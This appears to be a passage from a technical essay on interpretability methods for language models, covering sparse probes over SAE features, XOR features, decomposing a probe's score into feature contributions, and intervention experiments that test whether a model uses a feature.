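A sparse probe, which may use only a few dictionary features, shows how widely a label is spread over the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with the number of features allowed, so, like XORs, many ordinary concepts take more than one. A fair test of XORs has to choose the features jointly, which their selection rule does not do. In balanced data, A and B are each equally common whether the XOR is true or false, so the rule would pick a feature for the conjunction but skip those for A and B, leaving the probe at 75% accuracy.

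One can also train an ordinary probe and break its direction down afterwards. If an SAE rebuilds the activation as the sum of hⱼdⱼ plus a constant and an error e, the probe's score is

w·x = Σ hⱼ(w·dⱼ) + w·e + a constant.

Dictionary feature j contributes hⱼ(w·dⱼ) to the score. Comparing each term's average in the two groups shows where the difference in scores comes from. If one term dominates, the probe has found something close to a dictionary feature, whereas hundreds of contributing terms mean it has found a dense sum. If most of the difference is in w·e, the SAE has left out the signal, as it would with a very faint XOR.

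*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly traces probes back to features, using a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs a layer's computation instead of its activations. The features behind the probes included both specific ones, such as one for city names, and general ones, such as one for common English function words. A probe named after a concept can thus depend partly on features that have little to do with that concept.

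Transfer tests give evidence about how general a direction is by checking whether it works in other contexts, such as recipes instead of sentences about cities, or statements with other names in place of "Bob". They aren't evidence about whether the model uses the direction, because a by-product of the architecture might transfer perfectly and a feature that the model does use might be limited to English.

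Evidence that the model uses a feature has to come from changing the activations and observing the output. The probe direction is often a poor choice for making that change, because it can differ from the feature's own vector. For example, with φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the interference-free probe for feature 1 was (1, −0.75), but adding that vector to an activation adds 1.56 units of feature 1 and removes 0.94 units of feature 2. Any change in the output could come from either. Adding φ₁ itself, or the difference between the means of two groups that differ only in feature 1, avoids this problem.

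*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* separates the transcoder features that feed a probe from those that feed the model's output, and removes each group. In the four cases it lists, removing the features that fed only the probe changed none of the model's answers, even when there were about 244 such features. The corresponding experiment for an XOR would change the activation along δ and leave the vectors for A and B unchanged. If later layers use the XOR, the output should change in a way that depends on the XOR, and should change more than it does after an equally large change in a random direction. If the output doesn't change, the XOR may still matter for later tokens, or the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. The experiment therefore has to cover later positions and several layers to count as evidence that the model does not use the XOR.
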